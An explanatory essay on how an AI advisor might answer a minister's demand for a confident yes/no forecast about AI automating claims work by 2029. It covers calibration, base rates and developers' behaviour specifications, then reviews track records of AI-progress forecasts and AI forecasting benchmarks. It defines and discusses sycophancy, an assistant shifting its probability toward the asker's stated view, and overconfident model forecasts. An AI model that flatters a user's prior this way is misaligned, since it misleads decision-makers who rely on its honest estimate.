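# How an AI advisor should answer requests for confident technology forecasts

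## The request and the ideas needed to answer it

A technology forecast is a statement about what a technology will be able to do, or how widely people will use it, by some date. Governments and companies rely on such forecasts whenever they sign a long contract or plan a workforce. Some of their leaders now ask AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer in ordinary language, policy questions, and the technology they ask about is often AI itself. Answering well is difficult largely because many of these leaders want a definite answer, when usually anyone can honestly offer only a probability.

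In an invented case, a minister asks an AI assistant, "Will AI do most of my department's claims work by the end of 2029? Yes or no. I think it's hype." The department is choosing between a ten-year staffing contract, which is ready to sign, and a shorter one at a higher price.

Three easy replies would all fail the minister. If the assistant only says "no", the minister can't tell whether it puts the chance of a yes at 3% or 45%, and the two may call for different contracts. If it lists considerations (the models keep improving, the department's software is old, the unions will have views), the minister still has to make the estimate. If it agrees that it is mostly hype, it only repeats the minister's own opinion, which the minister may then count as a second opinion.

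### Leaders who already ask

The scene goes only slightly beyond what politicians have already done. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he used AI tools "quite often", if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) reported that his questions included what others had done and "should we think the complete opposite?" That is a sensible question to ask an adviser, but it works only if the adviser's view doesn't already lean towards the asker's.

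New Scientist magazine obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small and medium businesses were slow to take up AI, and ChatGPT replied with a ten-point list of barriers (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*). He also asked it to define "quantum" and "digital inclusion" and to suggest podcasts he could appear on, and he began the podcast request by stating his office (The Independent, *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*). When someone later asked for a copy of the disclosure, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology classed the information as already accessible by other means (*Response*, 2025).

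Kyle's question about small businesses was about the present and had many partial answers, so a list was a fair reply. The invented minister's question has one answer, which nobody will know until 2030. The minister also offers an opinion and demands a one-word reply. When users state their office, as Kyle did, it helps an assistant choose podcasts for them, but it also tells the assistant whom its answer would please.

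### Probability, calibration and discrimination

A probability forecast gives the chance that a clearly defined event will happen by a given date, such as "a 30% chance that this software project is finished by 31 December". The minister's sentence does not yet describe such an event. "Most" could mean most cases or most staff hours, and "do" could mean deciding a claim or drafting a decision for a clerk to approve. Before making a forecast, someone has to write a resolution criterion, which is the test for whether the event happened by the given date.

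An example with invented figures can help explain the remaining terms. Suppose a government has started many software projects and 30% of them finished on time. That 30% is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. The government now starts 100 more projects, and three forecasters each estimate every project's chance of finishing on time. Of the 100 projects, 30 finish on time.

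| Forecaster | Forecasts | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all 100 projects | 30 of 100 |
| B | 60% for 40 projects, 10% for the other 60 | 24 of the 40, 6 of the 60 |
| C | 95% for the same 40 projects, 2% for the other 60 | 24 of the 40, 6 of the 60 |

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. A is calibrated because 30% of the projects A gave a 30% chance of finishing on time did so. B is also calibrated, because 24 of the 40 projects B gave a 60% chance finished on time, as did 6 of the 60 B gave a 10% chance. C is not calibrated, because only 60% of the projects C gave a 95% chance finished on time.

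A only looked up the base rate and repeated it for all 100 projects. If the government can afford to keep only 40 of them, A's forecasts don't help it choose which ones. It would have to pick at random, and on average 12 of the 40 would finish on time. With B's forecasts, it can keep the 40 projects rated at 60%, and 24 finish on time. B has an ability that A lacks, called discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster without it can be perfectly calibrated and still be of no use to someone who has to choose between cases.

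C discriminates exactly as well as B and would pick the same 40 projects. C's numbers do harm when somebody budgets on them, expecting 38 of the 40 to finish when only 24 do. A minister needs an adviser's forecasts to have both discrimination, so that the answer reflects this department and this kind of work, and calibration, so that the number is reliable enough to base a contract on.

The base rate is still a reasonable place to start. If nothing else is known about a project, 30% is the right forecast, and a forecaster who ignores the base rate will usually do worse than A. But an assistant that answered every question about automation with the historical rate at which large public technology programmes meet their deadlines might be calibrated over hundreds of questions and still give the same probability for automating post sorting as for automating the judging of appeals.

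Calibration is also a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 30% chance, that doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong, since three in ten such events should happen. The minister will see only one outcome, after the contract has been running for years, so any reason to trust the number has to come from the adviser's record on other questions.

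### Priors and sycophancy

A prior is what someone believes before taking in a particular piece of evidence. For example, 30% is a reasonable prior that a new software project will succeed, and learning that the supplier has built the same system twice before might raise the estimate to 60%. The asker's prior is what they already believe about the question, stated or implied. Someone who says "I think it's hype" implies a low prior without giving a number.

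An advisor can legitimately learn from the asker's view. Suppose the advisor gives a project a 30% chance of success when a stranger asks. Then a manager who has sat through the progress meetings asks, and adds that the project is doomed. That remark is evidence, and it might justify a drop to 25%. If the advisor instead says 10%, five points of the drop come from learning and the other fifteen from sycophancy, which means moving an answer towards the asker's view by more than that view is worth as evidence. If the manager's view came only from a newspaper column that the advisor had also read, all twenty points would be sycophancy.

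By this definition, an assistant can be polite without being sycophantic. It can warmly agree that vendors have oversold AI to ministers before, as long as it still bases its probability on the evidence. Disagreement doesn't show independence either, because an assistant that raised its probability to look brave would also be letting the asker determine its answer. Researchers can measure the asker's influence by changing the opinion the asker states while keeping the question the same.

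How much the minister's opinion should count as evidence depends on what it is based on. A minister who has watched two automation pilots fail in the claims office knows something that the assistant probably doesn't. If the minister says only "I think it's hype", that is weak evidence about 2029.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both are relevant to the minister's question. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists calibration among the components of honesty and warns against evasive vagueness. A Claude model that followed it would not tell the minister "no" with more confidence than it had, or list considerations to avoid answering.

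OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised it around five values. Faithfulness to what people intend is the foundation, and the others are honesty and transparency, human agency, care, and minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the two that matter most here. Under honesty and transparency, a model should tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. Under human agency, it should leave people better able to understand their situation and make their own choices.

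Under the new Spec, a model may take a side when someone asks it to, but should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Newsroom America adds that users can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one. The minister who says "I think it's hype" has not asked for the sceptic's case. The edition of October 27, 2025 already told models that the factual parts of an answer should not vary with the phrasing of the question, and that a model should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user" (OpenAI, 2025). The word "solely" leaves a model free to change its stance for other reasons, such as what the manager learned in meetings.

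The demand for a one-word answer is harder to handle. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes of answering under uncertainty from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking suits a question like what the capital of Australia is, where the model can become more certain by looking up the answer. The model can't look up what will happen in 2029, and the ranking doesn't settle whether it should hedge.

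Suppose the likelier answer to a yes-or-no question has a 70% chance of being right, and the outcomes are given points that follow the ranking: 2 for confident and right, 1 for hedged and right, 0 for no answer, −1 for hedged and wrong, and −2 for confident and wrong. The confident reply earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 points on average, more than the hedged reply's 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If a confident error loses 4 points instead of 2, the confident reply's average falls to 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, below the hedged reply's 0.4. Both sets of points fit the ranking, but a different reply scores higher under each. The choice therefore depends on how bad a confident mistake would be, which for the minister depends on the two contracts.

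Other rules in the same edition conflict once somebody says "yes or no". OpenAI wanted models to communicate uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high. It named predictions of the future as one source of uncertainty. But it made this rule a guideline, the weakest level of authority, which context alone can override, and "yes or no" is fairly strong context. The rule against lying stood one level higher, so only an explicit instruction could set it aside, and it covered withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Careful readers could disagree about whether "yes or no" is an explicit instruction to leave out a large chance of being wrong. It probably isn't, because the minister was asking for brevity, and one short sentence can give both an answer and the probability that it is right.

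The worked examples in that edition do not help much. In one, a user insists on a one-word answer to a moral hypothetical about preventing a nuclear war, and the approved reply is "Yes", but there was no real doubt to convey. In another, a user demands that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin, which would not help a minister who has a contract to sign.

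By default, the 2025 edition had models express doubt in conversational phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer explicitly asked for them. That is reasonable for most conversations, but the decision here needs a percentage, because "it might" fits a 10% chance and a 50% chance equally well. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Manning, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude and found that the confidence the models stated was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers, often with half the calibration error. Those tests used trivia, science and common-misconception questions whose answers were already known, so the results are a reason to let a model state a percentage but only weak evidence that its percentages about 2029 are well calibrated.

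The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec removed most of the detailed style guidance and put more weight on judgment. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The Spec describes two failures in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. One is a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and so fails people in cases they did not foresee, and the other is a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and so substitutes its judgment for theirs. To avoid both, the model should raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, then leave the decision to the person. Mowshowitz reads this as a duty to warn people who are about to do something foolish and then let them do it.

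For the minister, that rules out agreeing, as well as ignoring the "yes or no" and giving an unrequested lecture. It does not settle whether the assistant should name the better contract. A recommendation might strengthen the minister's ability to choose, since it connects an abstract probability to the contract awaiting signature, but it might also make the choice for the minister. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they do not teach the model or the reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. He also observes that the five values often conflict, and that OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. Neither approach provides a probability for claims work in 2029 or a rule for when a probability is high enough to act on. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully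 reflect the Spec, so even the clear parts describe what OpenAI is aiming for.

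## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Most recent forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do were too low. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory, such as revenue and public concern, were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. People can use this record to partly check the minister's claim that AI is hype, because if it were, most forecasts of AI progress should have been too high.

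### One year of forecasts, scored

The AI Digest asked people to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed answers from the 421 people who took part. Five of the questions were about benchmarks, which are sets of test problems used to compare AI models.

| Measure | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
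|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
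| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of income scaled up to a full year. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing, so the last figure in that row may refer to the older outcome.

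The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. The FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The median of all the forecasts pooled was 40%.

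Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome, and between 111 and 149 people gave a valid range on each question. Averaged over the seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected. But 42% of the ranges missed on revenue, the question forecasters knew least about, so many people were overconfident there. Seven outcomes are also a small sample, however many people forecast them, because one surprise can make many forecasts wrong at once, as happened when revenue came out surprisingly high.

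Forecasters in the survey also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 65% chance of a higher rating for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

Most of these people came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI remarks that they were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else, but they still guessed only about half the actual revenue.

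### Forecasts that progress overtook

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with 18 months of progress. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

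Many of the forecasts in Todd's comparison come from LEAP, a standing panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and sends new questions each month to 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Several of their answers are already out of date.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
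|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026, in human working time | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
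| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

The programming figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted in a comment on that post that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved, and each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The task lengths come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panellists made those forecasts for December in April and May, and a new model had nearly reached the predicted lengths before the survey closed.

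Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain than the direction of their errors. Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between superforecasters and experts on 69% of the forecasts they compared, and superforecasters were slightly more optimistic about task length. An older tournament supports the ranking more strongly. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by the time it was written. Four were about AI, covering three benchmark scores and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On those four, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Across all the subjects in the tournament, though, superforecasters were about as accurate as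 experts in their own field.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in the field. Todd credits AI with solving one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate, and with solving hundreds of other important open problems by October.

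LEAP's experts did only slightly better. In 2025 they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's own estimate for the end of 2027 was 7%. Panellists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. One expert with a low forecast cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was "very far away" from anything serious on them, but the DeepMind head was much closer to the truth, despite having a product to promote.

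*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists two weaknesses of surveys of AI researchers. The surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, and different ways of asking a question produce substantially different answers. Optimistic respondents would have made the date earlier, so the first weakness can't explain why the forecast was as late as 2054, but the way the question was asked might partly explain it.

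### Forecasts that ran ahead

The best-known aggressive forecast is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against the first year and found that the quantities they could measure were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised that estimate to about 75%. A development that the scenario predicts in 12 months would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%.

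The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across predictions. Counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they think this is a worse guide. The pace also varied widely between predictions. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, while its revenue was slightly ahead. Todd adds that the scenario showed the outcome its creators thought most likely, which came earlier than their median. They would therefore have expected events to run behind the scenario more often than not.

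Company leaders missed more visibly. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that as a miss, along with Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. By September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts, and only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. But the site logs "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be extreme, so one in five is probably not the hit rate of company leaders in general.

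Some forecasts were good. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at 352 experts who predicted in 2016 what AI would be able to do by 2023. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% ranges. They were confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress in some technologies. In the 2022 tournament, the same groups that were too cautious about AI expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

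### Why the forecasts missed

Todd's main explanation is that forecasters leaned towards an older trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster pace continued. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had the same difficulty a year later. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model in January 2026 could do about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. That length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for a faster recent trend and guessed 24 hours. By early March a new model was measured at about 12 hours, and the guess already looked much too low. However, the measurement's margin of error ran from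 5.3 to 66 hours, so it can't establish precisely which trend is right.

A second cause is reading benchmark scores on a linear scale. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who thinks in equal steps expects 6% and then 8%. If the score is doubling, the next two values are 8% and 16%. Todd admits he made this mistake until late 2025. The opposite mistake is possible near the top of the scale, since a score of 60% can't double. Some people forecasting SWE-bench Verified results argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. They expected the best score to end up near 90%, but it ended up at about 81%.

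Out-of-date starting figures also misled people. The AI Digest survey's revenue question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling Epoch AI's figure instead of the survey's gives $19.2 billion, closer to the actual $30.4 billion but still far short, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

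A LEAP question had the same fault. Panellists read that AI assisted 2% of American working hours in late 2024. Most forecasters, according to Todd, expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and the figure turned out to be 5.7%. A later version of the study that produced the 2% figure put late-2024 use at about 4.1%. If these figures all measure the same thing, the forecasters underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth, since they expected it to double and it grew by about 40%.

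The last cause matters most to the minister. Benchmark gains don't necessarily change how people work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, unlike research on a system with millions of lines of code. One LEAP panellist wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that benchmarks suggest AI can manage with data on its use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

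Todd and Naam can both be right, since forecasters may underestimate how well AI will score even if the scores overstate what AI does at work. Todd also says that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

### Should an adviser move every forecast earlier?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which gives an advisor a fairly strong reason to shift all AI forecasts earlier. They underestimated it in the 2022 tournament, in the 2024 researchers' survey, and in LEAP in both 2025 and 2026. Different people made these errors on different questions, and the earlier errors were public knowledge by the end of 2025.

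The strength of the evidence depends on how many separate surprises there were. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of those numbers, about 1 in 32,000, and the forecasts would look absurd. But all four depended on language models improving quickly. If they tended to happen together, the joint chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but it is closer to one large surprise than to four.

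Forecasts that are too slow can also be identified sooner. LEAP's experts predicted 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the score was already 94% in 2026, so the error was clear four years early. If they had been too optimistic, nobody could be sure until 2030. A list of errors compiled in 2026 will therefore contain too many underestimates, even if it is compiled carefully. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because its questions all closed at the end of 2025, and its forecasts included both overestimates and underestimates.

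That survey also allows a rough test of the shift. If an adviser had increased the expected change in each median forecast in the first table by half, three of the forecasts would have improved and four would have got worse. The Cybench forecast would have risen from 62% to 75.5%, much closer to the actual 82%, and the forecasts for OSWorld and revenue would have improved too. But the SWE-bench Verified forecast would have risen from 88% to 96%, when the outcome was 80.9%, and the forecasts for RE-Bench, FrontierMath and public concern would also have been less accurate.

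How an adviser should adjust a forecast also depends on who made it. Company leaders' dates were already too early. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters on LEAP's panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs more. The superforecasters' median forecast is now that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028; the experts' median is 2030. An adviser who moves these newer forecasts earlier because older ones underestimated progress could be correcting the same error twice.

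A better remedy is to fix the causes by starting from the latest figures and giving the recent trend more weight. The 2022 tournament offers some support for this, because individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. However, the Forecasting Research Institute says the rule did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

The minister is asking both whether AI will be able to read a claim, apply the rules and reach a sound decision, and whether the department will have handed most of that work over to it by the end of 2029. Any 2024 forecast of AI's ability to do the work is probably too pessimistic, and the assistant should replace it with an estimate that starts from current models. The handover also depends on the department's software, its staff and the law. None of these surveys asked about anything like it, and their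 results on related questions, such as revenue and working hours, are mixed.

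## How well AI systems forecast

No survey has covered the minister's question, so the assistant would have to estimate the probability itself. The weight that estimate deserves depends on how accurate AI systems have been on other questions. The best specialised systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence on how well ordinary assistants forecast, or on how well any AI system forecasts the effects of a decision or events years away.

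### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, the main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Entrants forecast events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia, for instance whether a share price will have risen by a given date. The rest are "market" questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price of a bet works as a probability.

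Each forecast gets a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Entrants answer different questions, which vary in difficulty, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters answered one round in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions now have known outcomes. On those, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, slightly better than the market.

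The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported on July 16, 2026 that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and a Google DeepMind system had one of 0.14. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

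A test that finds no difference doesn't prove parity, because a somewhat worse system could also show no difference if the margin of error is wide. The institute therefore wrote only that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. But Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no system had done before.

The institute planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026. It doesn't appear to have published results by early December, so the claim of parity still depends on human forecasts from 2024.

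### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, replied within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, argues that the human forecasts were collected at one point in time from people who worked largely alone and updated little, although experiments have found that teams forecast better than individuals. The institute had already acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age.

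The age of those forecasts matters less than it might seem, because the superforecasters were predicting events that were then in the future, just as the AI systems are now. But the two groups answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters happened to get a favourable mix of close and nearly settled market questions. Correcting for the mix improved their score by only 0.0006.

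A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench compares one AI model with the median forecast of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, puts the crowd at about eight people per question, while even Good Judgment's basic commissions use 16 or more. The AI models are therefore compared with a small crowd whose members didn't confer, which is a higher standard than one superforecaster but a lower one than a good team.

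Good Judgment also objects that dataset questions suit machines, because they come with long historical records and clear base rates. It says some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It agrees that market questions are in some ways the better test of judgment, but ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5 submitted that exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

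Dominus therefore compared 527 entries with the price each had been given. Of these, 442 did reliably worse than the price. None did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few of 527 entries will appear to beat the price by luck. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017), which is a fair test because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters had seen the price too.

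The minister's question has no market price to copy, so how models forecast without one matters more. ForecastBench runs its own plain models with and without the price and converts their scores to an index on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. On market questions, the median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Repeating the price would have earned 70.9. The models without the price had no news either, so they were answering from memory, and an assistant that can search the web should do better.

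### FutureEval

Metaculus runs a separate series, FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, which makes copying harder, although a bot may still find a related market price online. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combines their forecasts into one. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

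| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means the better team gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the other team did, for example 61% instead of 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points, so the gap is no evidence that the professionals were better. The professionals had clearly won in the second quarter of 2025.

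Good Judgment's reply in July cited Metaculus as reporting that its professional forecasters had led every contest against bots "by a large margin". That description was out of date by September, when Metaculus published its spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

The best human forecasters still outperform any single bot. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. Part of the bot team's success therefore comes from combining ten good forecasts, and a leader who consults one assistant doesn't get that benefit.

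Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges that they are now close, and notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament that August. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

### The assistant a leader would use

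The systems near the top of these rankings differ from the assistants that ministers have on their phones. They usually consist of an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and discards what is outdated or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and chooses a final number.

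Metaculus also enters its own plain bots, which give a single model a news summary and a standard prompt. One of them won the bot tournament in the first quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus found none of them in the top ten and only one in the top 20. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, estimates that a good research program adds about as much accuracy as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that plain models lag by about six months and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

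If either estimate is right, a plain model now is roughly as good as the specialised systems were in the first half of 2026. But Metaculus's plain bots get more help than a hurried minister would give an assistant. Their prompt makes them work out how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about, and they have current news. An assistant told to answer "yes or no" may neither work through these steps nor check the news. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing web search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. Whether the assistant looked anything up probably matters more than which company made it.

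### Too confident or not confident enough

A system that is accurate on average can still be overconfident or underconfident. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built a test called KalshiBench from 300 questions on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Nel gave five models each question and its description, but no news, and concluded that all five were overconfident, GPT-5.2 most of all. When GPT-5.2 gave "yes" a probability above 90%, the answer was yes only 34% of the time.

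That figure is probably wrong. Nel asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and put the chance of "yes" below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly giving its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. The results for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. Only the results for Claude Opus 4.5 look sound.

We can avoid this problem by comparing each model's average confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer was right. GPT-5.2 was 80% confident and 65% right, while Claude Opus 4.5 was 74% confident and 69% right. The gaps for the other three models were 9 to 16 points. So all five models were overconfident, but by much less than in the headline figures.

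*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error. It tested 24 models on simulated worlds, which a computer can replay 1,000 times from the same starting point to find out how likely each event was. In a city-building game, the researchers selected events with a true probability of 5% or less. These events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The models should have been much more confident that the events wouldn't happen. Selecting only rare events exaggerates the error somewhat, because a forecast for a 1.5% event has far more room to be too high than too low.

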